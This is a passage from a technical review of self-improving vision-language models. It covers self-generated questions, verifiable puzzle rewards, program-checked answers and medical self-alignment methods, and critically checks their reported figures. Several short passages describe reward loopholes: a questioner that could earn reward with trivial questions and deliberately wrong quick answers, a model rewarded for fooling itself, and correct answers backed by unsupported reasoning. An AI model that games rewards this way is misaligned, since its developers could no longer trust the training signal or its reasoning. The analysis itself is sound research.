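Asking the model directly whether a question is valid can still add information. A model that gives a weight when asked for one may still be able to recognize that a photograph doesn't show weight, and the ten answers don't use that ability. This resembles the case of the wall clock, which a model invented in a caption and then denied when asked about it separately.

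The check on the majority answer is weaker. If the solver miscounts the windows because two of them blur together in the encoder's output, the supervisor will probably miscount too, since it receives the same output. The frozen judge similarly shared the voting model's error about the inner square.

An appendix reports how accurate the supervisor was during Qwen3-VL's training. A larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, judged which samples were bad, meaning the question was invalid or the answer was wrong. The supervisor caught about 90% of the bad samples (its recall), and about 70% of the samples it rejected were bad (its precision). Neither figure got steadily worse during training, so there is no sign that the model learned to approve everything.

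The share of bad samples left after filtering depends on how many candidates were bad to begin with. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are bad, the supervisor rejects 450 of them along with about 190 good ones, which leaves about 50 bad samples among 357, or 14%. If 700 were bad, and the supervisor still caught 90% of them with 70% of its rejections correct, 70 of the remaining 100 samples would be bad, which is no better than rejecting at random. Filtering therefore works only if the questioner produces a fair share of good questions, which the reward for valid questions presumably encourages.

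The test is also limited to Qwen3-VL, although the supervisor mattered far more for Qwen2.5-VL. The grader is another Qwen model and may overlook some of the same errors. The figures combine invalid questions with wrong answers, so a supervisor that detected invalid questions well but wrong answers poorly could still have a high recall.

Human ratings give a better idea of how much checking the answers helps. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people check the labels of 500 generated questions. Majority answers were right 76.4% of the time, and answers that a model judge had accepted were right 82.2% of the time. The judge was prompted much as in RISE, to give a simple verdict on one proposed answer. Such a check seems to remove about a quarter of the wrong labels.

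In a system that computes its answers with programs, Heakl and colleagues also tested a checker that shared its weights with the model whose claims it checked. The checker rejected 244 of 247 claims that the researchers had falsified, so it did not simply accept everything. But it also accepted some of the model's own claims that at least two of four other checkers rejected. These made up 27% of the accepted claims about arrows in diagrams, 8% of those about chart values, and none of those about whether an object was present. The other checkers can be wrong too, but the pattern suggests that sharing weights is most dangerous where the image is hard to read.

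### Where the images come from

RISE trains on "unlabelled" images in the sense that it ignores their labels. The images come from Vision-47K, a collection of about 47,000 questions. Vision-SR1 used the same collection with the answers included. The supplement to VisPlay, an earlier system that used the same images, lists roughly 12,000 pictures from exams and textbooks, 10,000 charts, 8,000 medical images, 7,000 driving scenes and 10,000 others. Someone had already judged each picture suitable for a question. Xu and colleagues do not test the loop on ordinary snapshots, which would probably lead to more questions like the one about the weight of the bus.

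Similar systems also take their images from existing datasets. V-Zero's 4,000 images come from a training set for mathematical and visual reasoning, most of it geometry. EvoLMM uses about 1,000 images from each of six datasets, including the chart collection ChartQA, and improves most on the ChartQA benchmark.

### Five other designs

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the questioner with 1 − |2c − 1|, which is exactly twice RISE's difficulty score, and subtracts a penalty for near-duplicate questions about the same image. It uses no supervisor. The estimated accuracy of its pseudo-labels fell from 72% to 65% and then 61% over three rounds as the questions became harder.

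*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces questions with a game in which four players see an image and a fifth, the spy, sees a blank one. All five give clues about the picture, and the other four then vote on who the spy is. The program has a record of the spy's identity, so it can check the votes without a pseudo-label. Training on computer-generated scenes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six reasoning benchmarks from 41.1 to 44.3.

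*EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses continuous rewards. The solver's reward for an answer rises with the share of five answers that agree with it, and the questioner's reward is highest when the five are moderately divided, for example three to one to one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 2.7 points on ChartQA and 0.9 on MathVision, while a majority-vote reward lowered its MathVision score by 1.4. When training changed all the weights instead of small added matrices, the questioner sometimes became repetitive.

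In *V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the questioner writes a multiple-choice question and a quick answer. If the quick answer matches the solver's majority answer, the reward is min(c, 1 − c). If it differs, the reward is 0.5c, to encourage questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over six benchmarks rose from 49.9 to 51.9.

MM-Zero uses no real images. Xu and colleagues report that it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's MathVision score by 8.1 points, close to RISE's gain of 8.8. On questions about everyday scenes, they report a gain of only 0.8 points, compared with 2.9 for RISE. Real images may therefore matter less for mathematics than for everyday scenes.

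V-Zero's reward has a loophole. The questioner could ask something trivial and give a wrong quick answer. The solver's answers would all agree, so c would be 1 and the reward 0.5, equal to the highest reward for a question whose quick answer matches. The filter on c, which V-Zero also sets at 0.3 to 0.8, would keep such questions out of the solver's training but could leave it with little to learn from. This doesn't seem to have happened, since a larger model rated the questions as harder after training than before.

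### Does the questioner need training?

V-Zero gives the clearest evidence that training the questioner helps. With the questioner frozen, the solver's average on general benchmarks fell from 59.3 to 58.7, while training both roles raised it to 61.9. But the untrained questioner followed the required format only 64.9% of the time, compared with 99.1% after one round of training, so part of the benefit may come from learning the format rather than from asking harder questions.

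VisPlay's results are less favourable. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training the solver on questions from an untrained questioner apparently lowered the average score from 40.4 to 38.3, but the seven scores listed for that run average 46.1. Averaging the listed scores for the full method gives 44.0 after one round, 41.0 after two and 49.9 after three, so it beat the run with the untrained questioner only after the third round.

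*Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) treats question writing as a goal in itself. It reports that training on unlabelled images substantially improved the models' questions but left their ability to answer questions largely unchanged. Better questions do not necessarily produce a better solver unless the solver also trains on them.

### The same methods on the same models

The reported gains are hard to compare because the starting scores differ. VisPlay reports an MMMU score of 23.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training, whereas RISE reports 49.7. VisPlay also reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 32.8 to 90.5 on a yes-or-no test of hallucination. The starting score is well below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required format and that training fixed this.

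Heakl and colleagues applied three of the methods to Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on ten benchmarks. VisPlay changed the average score by −0.2 to +0.3 points, EvoLMM added 0.2 to 0.3, and Vision-Zero added 0.5 to 0.8. Heakl and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may have tuned these three less carefully. Newer models may also have less to gain. Vision-Zero, which gained the most at all three sizes, is the only one of the three whose votes a program can check against a known answer. The comparison did not include RISE, so the only evidence for its four-point gain on Qwen3-VL-8B is still its developers' own tests.

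## Tasks whose answers are known by construction: SSL-R1 and program-checked questions

A training task can be built so that its answer is known in advance, as in Vision-Zero's game. For example, if a program rotates a photograph by 90 degrees and asks the model for the angle, the reply can be checked against the known rotation, without a vote or a judge. SeVa also alters images, but it has to assume that the altered copy leads to a worse answer. *SSL4RL* (2025) generalizes the approach by corrupting an image in a known way, asking the model what the corruption was, and rewarding a correct reply.

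### Five puzzles from each photograph

Researchers used such puzzles to train image encoders without labels before vision-language models existed, and the nine-tile jigsaw dates from 2016. According to *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025), jigsaws were generally weaker than other methods for that purpose, but they suit a model that answers in text because it can write down the order of the tiles without drawing anything.

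In *SSL-R1*, Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026) made 591,000 puzzles of five kinds from 118,000 everyday photographs and trained Qwen2.5-VL on them with GRPO. The table shows the results of training the 3-billion-parameter model on one kind at a time.

| Puzzle | Reward | Accuracy on the puzzle (%) | Average gain on 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match six numbered points on a photo with those on a warped copy | Share of points matched | 0.0 → 92.2 | 2.1 |
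| Put nine shuffled tiles in order | Share of tiles placed | 0.0 → 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Give the angle by which a copy has turned | 1 or 0 | 18.6 → 99.7 | 1.8 |
| Pick the crop that comes from the same photo | 1 or 0 | 47.3 → 98.1 | 1.6 |
| Pick the piece that fills a hole covering half the photo | 1 or 0 | 17.7 → 74.1 | 1.5 |

Every puzzle also gives 0.2 for using the required format. The first two puzzles give partial credit, without which the model would have learned almost nothing at first. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, and the untrained model never found the right one. If only a perfect order counted, all 16 sampled answers would usually score 0, and GRPO would have no differences to learn from. A random order puts one tile in the right place on average, but the number varies, so partial credit gives GRPO different scores to compare.

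The two hardest puzzles helped most. Rotation and crop matching soon became too easy, with rewards close to the maximum. Harder versions generally produced larger gains, but rotating images in steps of 45 degrees instead of 90 produced a smaller one. Skill at rotation was also narrow. After practising with four angles, the model scored 49.8% on puzzles with eight, about what it would get by solving only the four familiar angles.

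Training on all five puzzles raised the 3B model's average from 54.9 to 58.3 and the 7B model's from 58.9 to 62.8, with gains on every benchmark. Nearly half of the 3B model's gain came from MMVP (43.3 to 54.7), which tests details that CLIP tends to miss, and DA-2K (51.9 to 61.7), which tests depth perception. Training on all five puzzles scored 1.3 points higher than training on the best single puzzle, but it also took twice as many steps. Training the 7B model on jigsaws alone, with Visual Jigsaw's code, produced three quarters of the gain it got from all five.

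Some of the improvement may not come from better vision. The untrained model scored below chance on several puzzles, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Training on any of the other four puzzles raised its accuracy at crop matching from about 47% to at least 85%, so it may have learned to handle questions with several images. A run that rewarded only the format would help separate these effects, but Xie and colleagues don't report one.

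After training on the puzzles, ThinkLite-VL, a Qwen2.5-VL model already trained to reason, improved on all five mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, by 5.3 points on MathVision and by less than a point on three others. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) reports gains of 4.2% to 5.2% on three tests of high-resolution images and visual search.

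### Right answers with unsupported reasoning

A known answer lets a program check the model's conclusion but not its reasoning. In *PuzzleCraft*, Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on similar puzzles and had a 72-billion-parameter model judge whether the written reasoning supported the final answer. The share of responses in which it did rose early in training but could later fall while the puzzle reward kept rising.

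To slow this decline, they gave each puzzle the weight

$$w = 4\,d\,(1-d)\,\sqrt{v}$$

where d is the group's average reward and v measures how varied its answers are, from 0 to 1. Suppose a puzzle has six options and one of eight answers is right. If the other seven all name the same wrong option, w is 0.20. If they are spread over the five wrong options, w is 0.43. Jeddi and colleagues argue that repeated answers shrink the advantages in GRPO, but the rewards in these two groups are identical, so the advantages are too. The weighting still worked better than weighting by difficulty alone, for reasons that remain unclear. With it, jigsaw training raised the averages of three Qwen3-VL models by 1.9 to 3.0 points.

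### Computing the answer from a record of the image

Puzzles test how the parts of a picture fit together more than what the picture means. The questions in VQS, which Heakl and colleagues published in September 2026, are about the picture's content. The model describes the picture in a fixed format, and a program computes the answers from that description.

1. The model, acting as parser, fills in a form. For a photograph, the form lists objects, their attributes, positions and relations. For a chart it lists the values, for a diagram the labelled parts and arrows, and for an infographic the figures.
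2. A hand-written template reads the form, writes a question and computes the answer. From the entries 1,334 for China and 340 for the U.S., it asks how much higher China is and computes 994.
3. The model rewords the question, and the answer stays the same.
4. The model looks at the image again and checks each fact the template used, one at a time. A single rejection removes the question.
5. The program also removes questions that the model can often guess without the image, and those that the solver gets right every time or never.
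6. GRPO trains the solver, with a reward of 0.9 for matching the computed answer and 0.1 for the format.

A judge therefore remains in step 4, but like the judge in RLAIF-V it rules on single facts.

The same checks train the parser. It writes four records per image and learns from the one with the largest share of confirmed facts, if that record is clearly better than the average. Judged against human annotations, the parser became more accurate on photographs, charts and diagrams, so it did not merely learn to pass the checks.

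The human raters judged 94.4% of VQS answers correct, compared with 76.4% of majority answers. VQS kept fewer questions, 76% against 92%. Out of 500 questions, VQS would give about 359 right and 21 wrong answers, and voting would give about 351 right and 109 wrong. The program thus removes most of the wrong labels without reducing the number of right ones.

Qwen3-VL's average score over ten benchmarks rose by 3.2 points at 2 billion parameters, 2.3 at 4 billion and 2.4 at 8 billion. VisPlay and EvoLMM raised it by at most 0.3 points. After three rounds, the 2-billion-parameter model's gain reached 3.8 points. One round added 1.5 to 1.8 points on models from three other families.

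Label accuracy can't fully explain this advantage. When the 2B solver trained on questions from an untrained parser, its score fell from 59.2 to 58.0, even though 86.8% of the answers were right. VisPlay's labels were probably less accurate, yet its score rose slightly. The choice of questions also matters, and people contributed a good deal to it by writing 70 families of templates. With only ten of these families, the gain was 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

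### Errors that the program lets through

A template can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer if its record of the image is wrong or incomplete. In one published case, the template added the three highest values on a chart of spending as a share of GDP and got 14.4. The fact check caught the error because the parser had misread three of the values. But the record also stopped at 2023, while the values on the chart continued to rise through 2030. If the parser had read every value up to 2023 correctly, all the facts would have passed the check and the sum would still have been wrong. Counts can be wrong in a similar way because the form for photographs has room for only ten objects.

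The question can also fail to match the calculation, though rewording rarely caused this. In the 8B model's sample, all four mismatches came from swapping two years in a comparison, which reversed the correct answer. Mismatches were more common when the model wrote both the question and the program. Only 85.3% of these questions matched what their program computed, and the solver scored one point lower.

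Ambiguity is harder to detect. The question about China doesn't name the quantity it compares. If an infographic showed two measures for each country, the subtraction would be correct for one measure, but the solver could reasonably use the other.

### SIMIT: choosing the answer before making the picture

VQS needs a correct reading of an existing picture. In *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, November 2026), the model instead chooses an answer first and then makes a picture to fit it. *SIMIT* uses these examples for test-time training, which updates a model's weights to prepare it for particular unlabelled test questions. Its main model, BAGEL-7B, can both read and generate images.

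1. Given a test image and question, the model writes similar questions, each with a short answer and a description of a picture in which that answer would be true. It writes more of them when it is less confident about the test question.
2. It sorts each description into one of 17 categories. It generates natural scenes itself. For the other 16, which include charts, tables, geometry and molecules, it writes a specification that a fixed program draws. For a pentagon in a circle, the model gives the centre, radius and number of sides, and the program computes the corners.
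3. The model scores how well the picture matches the description, and tries again if the score is below 50 out of 100.
4. A filter removes examples that the model finds very easy or very hard.
5. The remaining examples go into the prompt before the test question, or the model trains on them.

The answers are correct by construction only if every step works. The model writes the specification that the renderer draws, and the check in step 3 compares the picture with the description, so it can miss an answer that was wrong from the start. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged 12% of SIMIT's sampled training answers to be wrong, compared with 33–38% for methods that reward the model's own answers. This comparison somewhat favours SIMIT, because SIMIT answers questions the model invented, whereas the other methods have to label the test questions themselves.

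The gains below are averages over 17 benchmarks, relative to BAGEL's original scores. Runtime is a multiple of the time needed for plain answering.

| Method | Average gain (%) | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 32 answers, no training | 0.4 | 19 |
| Training on majority votes | 0.6 | 75 |
| Training on frequency rewards | 2.1 | 41 |
| SIMIT, training separately for each question | 1.7 | 47 |
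| SIMIT, training on examples for the whole test set | 6.4 | 55 |
| SIMIT, examples in the prompt only | 7.0 | 25 |
| SIMIT, whole-set training and examples in the prompt | 7.2 | 55 |

The captioning set NoCaps and the question sets OK-VQA and VizWiz account for 83% of the gain from examples in the prompt. The other 14 benchmarks improved by 1.4% on average. The method also uses some labels, since Kaya and colleagues tuned it and its training-based rivals on 50 labelled examples per benchmark. Without the confidence-based budget and the difficulty filter, which needed most of that tuning, whole-set training still gained 4.4%. Removing the renderers as well reduced the gain to 1.7%.

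Majority voting fails on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs. BAGEL often replies "unanswerable" even when the picture contains the answer. In training on majority votes, "unanswerable" won 99.2% of the time, so the reward could hardly correct the habit. SIMIT's examples helped indirectly. For a question about a cat's colour, the examples were questions about how many legs a cat had and whether it was sitting. The model then answered "brown" instead of "unanswerable", although neither example was about colour. It may have learned from them that such questions have answers. If so, it might also answer when the photograph doesn't contain the answer, and the overall VizWiz score doesn't separate those cases.

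### Open description and expert images

Programs can give exact rewards only for what they can compute or draw, such as positions, angles, counts, comparisons and chart values. VQS's gains follow this pattern. Its largest gains among template families were 7.4 points on questions about differences between chart values and 5.8 points on questions about connections in diagrams. Scores on questions about whether an object is present fell by 0.2 points. Heakl and colleagues suggest that the model already answered these reliably, but invented objects are the error that most self-alignment methods try to reduce.

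The evidence on open description is mixed. With SIMIT's examples in the prompt, BAGEL's score on NoCaps rose from 0.755 to 1.162, but its scores on three other captioning sets rose by about 1% or less. These scores measure how closely the wording matches human captions, so the large gain may reflect a change of style and doesn't show that the captions contain fewer hallucinations. Training on SIMIT's examples for one benchmark raised scores on other benchmarks in the same domain by 4.3% on average, but by only 0.5% in other domains. Training on the examples for VizWiz lowered the score on the Chinese version of MMBench by 10.4%.

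Planting errors in captions could bring tasks with known answers closer to open description. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026), a model proposes a small change to a correct caption, such as a different colour or count, and a fixed program makes the edit. The same model then judges the altered caption, repairs it and judges the repair. The program records the change, but the rewards depend on the model's verdicts. If the edit replaces "red" with "crimson", the caption may still be true, yet the model earns a reward for fooling itself. Training raised Qwen3.5-2B's average score on four tests of matching captions to images from 83.2 to 86.9, but changes on broader tasks were limited and uneven.

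There is little direct evidence about expert images. SSL-R1 trained on everyday photographs, and neither its benchmarks nor SIMIT's include a medical test. The closest result is VQS's gain of 7.4 to 9.6 points on MMMU, whose college-level questions include some medical images, but that figure covers all subjects. A model could probably reassemble a chest X-ray from the outline of the ribs without noticing a fracture. A program could divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest if the model had measured both correctly, but the program could not compute whether a faint shadow is a tumour.

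## Self-alignment in medicine: HSCR and Med-Evo

Hospitals hold large archives of scans, but few come with questions and answers that a model could learn from. Labelled cases of rare diseases are scarce because a specialist has to read each case to confirm the diagnosis, and most records are private (Dai, Liu and colleagues, *RSIMed*, 2026). Labels from one hospital may also be a poor guide to another, because patients and practices differ between institutions (Fan, Pu and colleagues, *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, 2026). A model that could learn from unlabelled cases at the hospital that uses it would avoid many of these problems.

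Self-alignment is difficult in medicine because no program can check a diagnosis, and these methods are meant to save the time of the specialists who can.

### HSCR: wrong answers from the model's own habits

HSCR (hierarchical self-contrastive rewarding) builds preference pairs for a medical vision-language model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HSCR*, applied it to LLaVA-Med 1.5, a relative of LLaVA trained on biomedical images and text. The preferred answer is the correct one from the model's instruction data. The model itself supplies the rejected answers:

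1. It processes the question twice, once with all the image vectors and once with a random 70% of them removed.
2. A program compares the logits from the two passes. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. The ten tokens whose scores change most are the ones that depend most on the picture.
3. The program replaces those tokens with others that depend little on the picture.
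4. Different replacements produce several wrong answers. The program ranks them by their similarity in meaning to the correct answer and keeps three that are clearly spaced, at least 0.1 apart in similarity.

The comparison in steps 2 and 3 uses

$$P_{\text{diff}} = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\beta)\,\ell_{\text{full}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{reduced}}\big]$$

where ℓ_full and ℓ_reduced are the logits with the complete and the reduced image, β is 0.9, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the correct answer is "There is a small effusion on the left", an effusion being fluid around the lung. With the complete image, "left" has a logit of 3 and "right" a logit of 2. With most of the image gone, "left" drops to 1 and "right" stays at 2. The combined score is 1.9 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.8 for "left" and 1.9 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.0 for "right". The model is just as ready to write "right" when it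 can hardly see the scan, so "right" is a plausible product of its language habit and goes into the rejected answer.

SeVa also obtains rejected answers by degrading the visual input, but it treats them all as equally bad. HSCR grades them. If y_w is the correct answer and y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the wrong ones, from most to least similar to it, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{j} \ell_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_j) + \sum_{j<m} \ell_{\text{DPO}}(y_j, y_m)$$

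where ℓ_DPO(a, b) is the DPO loss with a preferred to b. The second sum teaches the model to prefer a wrong answer to a worse one. Each training entry therefore yields six comparisons, three in each sum, and Jiang and colleagues used only 2,000 entries.

They tested the model on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, which contain questions about radiology images, and on PathVQA, which covers pathology slides. Closed questions have a fixed answer such as yes or no, and the score is accuracy. For open questions, the score is recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The last column averages the gains on all six scores, three closed and three open.

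| Training of LLaVA-Med 1.5 | VQA-RAD, closed | SLAKE, closed | PathVQA, closed | Average gain, six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.62 | 56.49 | 59.75 | – |
| Pairs from GPT-4o | 57.20 | 57.96 | 60.35 | 0.4 |
| HSCR, correct against wrong only | 58.31 | 57.78 | 60.05 | 1.0 |
| HSCR, wrong against worse only | 57.65 | 60.32 | 62.12 | 2.0 |
| HSCR, both | 60.13 | 63.46 | 64.17 | 4.0 |

Jiang and colleagues compare the GPT-4o pairs with the full method, but those pairs only contrast a preferred answer with a rejected one. A fairer comparison is with HSCR's first sum alone, where using the model's own mistakes gives an advantage of only about half a point. Most of the benefit comes from the grading. Oddly, comparisons between two wrong answers teach the model more than comparisons with the right one. The paper's explanation is that they carry finer distinctions, but this is untested.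 The full method also makes twice as many comparisons per entry as either half, and no run tests the same number of ordinary pairs.

### Why GPT-4o's mistakes taught so little

To find out why GPT-4o's pairs were weak, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o and LLaVA-Med each write rejected answers for the same biomedical images, then measured how probable the resulting data were under LLaVA-Med. Most of the GPT-4o data had a probability below 0.5, while most of LLaVA-Med's own data were above 0.6. These are presumably averages per token, since a whole caption would have a far smaller probability. POVID has the same weakness, because its mistakes also came from a stronger model.

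The finding applies only to the rejected answers. The correct answers still come from a dataset, so HSCR saves the cost of producing wrong answers, which are not the expensive part of a medical preference pair. A hospital with only unlabelled scans could not use it.

Correct answers from a dataset can also distort what the model learns. Reference answers in medicine tend to be short and structured, while models write longer explanations. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, trained a model with references as the preferred answers and its own answers as the rejected ones. The model copied the references' length and got better at distinguishing the two kinds of answer, but its medical accuracy did not improve. HSCR is probably less prone to this problem, because its rejected answers differ from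 the correct ones in a limited number of tokens.

HSCR's ranking of the wrong answers is a weaker point. One word can decide whether a report is correct, and Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues give left and right as their example. "There is a small effusion on the right" has nearly the same wording as the correct answer above, so a similarity measure would probably rank it highest among the wrong answers. A doctor might prefer "There is an abnormality in the chest", which is vague but doesn't name the wrong side. HSCR would then train the model to prefer the answer about the effusion.

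Their own method, FIRE-MPO, keeps the model's answer and changes only the clinically wrong phrases, so that both answers in a pair share the same style. The loss counts only those phrases. When three trained models scored the same correct chest X-ray reports, FIRE-MPO gave the medical words the highest reward in 59% of reports, compared with 14% for plain DPO. But it too needs the true answers to find and correct the errors.

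HSCR's claim to the best results among open models also needs correcting, because its comparison table uses STLLaVA-Med's scores from before preference training. The finished STLLaVA-Med scored higher than HSCR on VQA-RAD's open questions (37.12 against 35.92) and closed questions (60.35 against 60.13), and on SLAKE's open questions (46.69 against 45.32). HSCR still scored higher on SLAKE's closed questions and on PathVQA.

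### Borrowed judgment: STLLaVA-Med, MMedPO and MedGR²

Unlike HSCR, STLLaVA-Med writes its own questions. In *Self-Training Large Language and Vision Assistant for Medical Question-Answering*, Sun, Qin and colleagues (2024) had the model ask a question about each of 10,000 medical images and answer it twice. GPT-4o, given the image, graded both answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and the answer with the higher grade became the preferred one. DPO on these pairs raised recall on SLAKE's open questions from 40.13 to 46.69. The F1 score, which also penalizes superfluous words, rose only from 10.97 to 11.46, so much of the gain in recall may come from longer answers. In a published example, the model correctly finds dark lesions in a spleen both before and after this training, and the later answer only adds an explanation of what such lesions are.

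*MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses knowledge of where disease appears and which errors matter. A detection tool finds the part of a scan most likely to show a lesion, and noise is added only there. Training then favours the correct answer with the clean scan over the same answer with the noisy one. For rejected texts, GPT-4o picks the model's worst hallucination or writes a new one. Several medical language models, which do not see the image, agree on a score for how clinically meaningful each rejected text is, and this score weights the pair in the loss. An absurd error, such as a gallstone in the lung, should count for little. LLaVA-Med 1.5 rose from 61.30 to 73.08 on SLAKE's closed questions. The same model without this training has 56.49 in HSCR's table, so the two methods' gains cannot safely be compared. Adding noise to the lesion instead of the whole scan helped by one point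 on SLAKE and by 0.07 on VQA-RAD.

Zhi, Guo and Li (2026), in *MedGR²*, train a data generator and a reward model in a loop. The generator writes questions and answers about medical images, the reward model scores them, and the high-scoring examples become training data for a third model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That model's answers are used to update the reward model, and the best examples can also update the generator. The loop starts with substantial outside help. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is the initial generator, GPT-4o supplies 2,000 preference pairs, and radiologists' reports serve as examples of top-scoring text. MedGR² reached 87.45% on the OmniMedVQA benchmark, compared with 81.32% for ordinary supervised training. However, the size of this advantage is in doubt because the results table appears to contain an error: the supervised 3B and 7B models have identical scores, to two decimals,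 on six of the eight image types.

Preference training in medicine did less well in an independent test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, trained LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision with nine variants of DPO, starting from the same 10,000 instructions for each model. On three sets of medical questions, their version of MMedPO gained 1.4 points with LLaVA-Med and 2.7 with HuatuoGPT-Vision, while plain supervised training on the same instructions gained 2.3 and 2.8. The variant most like HSCR, which pairs the correct answer with the model's own answer to a noisy image, gained 0.3 and 2.0. Kim and colleagues did not test HSCR's graded comparisons, which account for most of its reported gain.

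Two experts also reviewed 40 of LLaVA-Med's image captions. They found severe misreadings in 82.5% before training, 85% after supervised training and 67.5% after MMedPO. The best variant, which used mistakes written by GPT-4o, still had severe misreadings in 50%. Preference training reduced these errors, a benefit that wasn't visible in accuracy on short questions. But a model that badly misreads half its images is a poor source of signals for its own improvement.

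### Med-Evo: learning from the cases at hand

*Med-Evo* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) trains a model at test time without correct answers. It uses the same loop as MM-UPT but chooses the pseudo-label differently, because 32 descriptions of a scan may all be worded differently, leaving no majority.

1. The model answers a test question 32 times.
2. A separate text encoder turns each answer into a vector, and a program averages the vectors.
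3. The answer whose vector lies nearest this average becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Sixteen of the answers receive rewards according to how closely they resemble the pseudo-label, and GRPO updates the model.

For open questions the reward is

$$r = 0.85\,E + 0.05\,J + 0.10\,S, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}$$

E is 1 if the answer matches the pseudo-label exactly and 0 if not. J is the number of words the two share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. S measures closeness in meaning, where d is the distance between the two vectors and d_max is the largest such distance in the group. Only E applies to closed questions.

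The average makes sense if answers that lie close together mean similar things. But an encoder may place "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" close together, because they are about the same subject and share most of their words. Suppose the model gives ten answers about a chest X-ray. Six are "pleural effusion", one is "no pleural effusion" and three are "clear lungs". If, for simplicity, the encoder places these answers on a line at 0, 1 and 4 respectively, the average position is (6 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 4) / 10 = 1.3.

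| Answer | Times given | Distance from the average | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 6 | 1.3 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| No pleural effusion | 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | +2.96 |
| Clear lungs | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | −0.56 |

The single answer that denies an effusion is nearest the average, so it becomes the pseudo-label. If the patient does have an effusion, majority voting would have chosen correctly, but Med-Evo makes the right answer less likely and its opposite much more likely.

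The partial credit can favor a wrong answer over a correct one even when the pseudo-label is right. If the pseudo-label were "pleural effusion", the answer "no pleural effusion" would get 0.033 for shared words and 0.075 for closeness, for a total of 0.108. "Fluid around the lung" means the same as the pseudo-label but shares no words with it, so it could get at most 0.10. The exact-match term dominates the reward, which limits the effect of this error, but the correct paraphrase gets nothing from that term.

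The positions in this example are invented, and real vectors have many more dimensions. On SLAKE, Xu and colleagues found that the central answer matched the true one more often than the majority answer did, which is good evidence that the method works better on average. They do not report how often the central answer reverses a finding or names the wrong side of the body, the errors a hospital would most need to know about. Comparing negations and sides separately, before any averaging, would catch the case in the table.

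### Thirty-six questions, two and one

Xu and colleagues tested Med-Evo on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and on MedVLM-R1, a small medical model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The table gives accuracy on closed questions and, in the last column, how many more questions each model answered correctly after Med-Evo training than before.

| Model and test set | Closed questions | Untrained | Majority vote | Med-Evo | Extra correct answers |
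|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SLAKE | 355 | 68.73 | 72.68 | 78.87 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VQA-RAD | 251 | 68.53 | 68.13 | 69.32 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VQA-Med | 109 | 56.88 | 55.96 | 57.79 | 1 |
| MedVLM-R1, SLAKE | 355 | 61.41 | 71.27 | 71.55 | 36 |
| MedVLM-R1, VQA-RAD | 251 | 49.00 | 57.37 | 61.75 | 32 |
| MedVLM-R1, VQA-Med | 109 | 44.04 | 38.53 | 48.62 | 5 |

The paper gives the sizes of the complete datasets but not of the test sets. The numbers of closed questions above are those that fit the percentages, since each score must correspond to a whole number of correct answers. The same reasoning gives 706 open questions for SLAKE and 200 for VQA-RAD. The totals, 1,061 for SLAKE and 451 for VQA-RAD, match the test set sizes that Kim and colleagues list.

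For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gains on VQA-RAD and VQA-Med are far too small to count as evidence of improvement. The SLAKE gain is substantial, at 10.14 points (the abstract gives 10.43), but SLAKE's 355 test questions concern only 96 images. A model that learns to read one scan better may get several questions right at once, so these questions provide weaker evidence than 355 independent ones would.

It is also unclear why Med-Evo did better than majority voting on these questions. When the only answers are "yes" and "no", the average lies closer to the more frequent one, so the central answer is the majority answer. The reward is also the same, because only exact matches count on closed questions. The two methods should therefore train the model identically on such questions, but on SLAKE they differ by 22 correct answers with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and by one with MedVLM-R1. Some answers may have been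 longer than one word, which would split the vote. Training on the open questions, where the methods do differ, may have improved the model generally. Chance may also have contributed, since each result is a single figure without a range.

### Why few answer options make voting risky

With majority voting, MedVLM-R1 gave six fewer correct answers on VQA-Med. Fan and colleagues explain how this can happen in their text-only work on medical exam questions. In open mathematics problems, wrong answers vary, which limits the damage of a mistaken vote. That variety is missing here because with two options every wrong answer is the same, so a mistaken majority trains the model in the wrong direction on the whole group of sampled answers.

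To separate this effect from the difficulty of medicine, Fan and colleagues used majority voting to train one model on the same competition mathematics problems in two formats. Accuracy rose steadily when the model had to write out the answer, but rose at first and then collapsed when it chose among four options. This is strong evidence that the format matters regardless of the subject.

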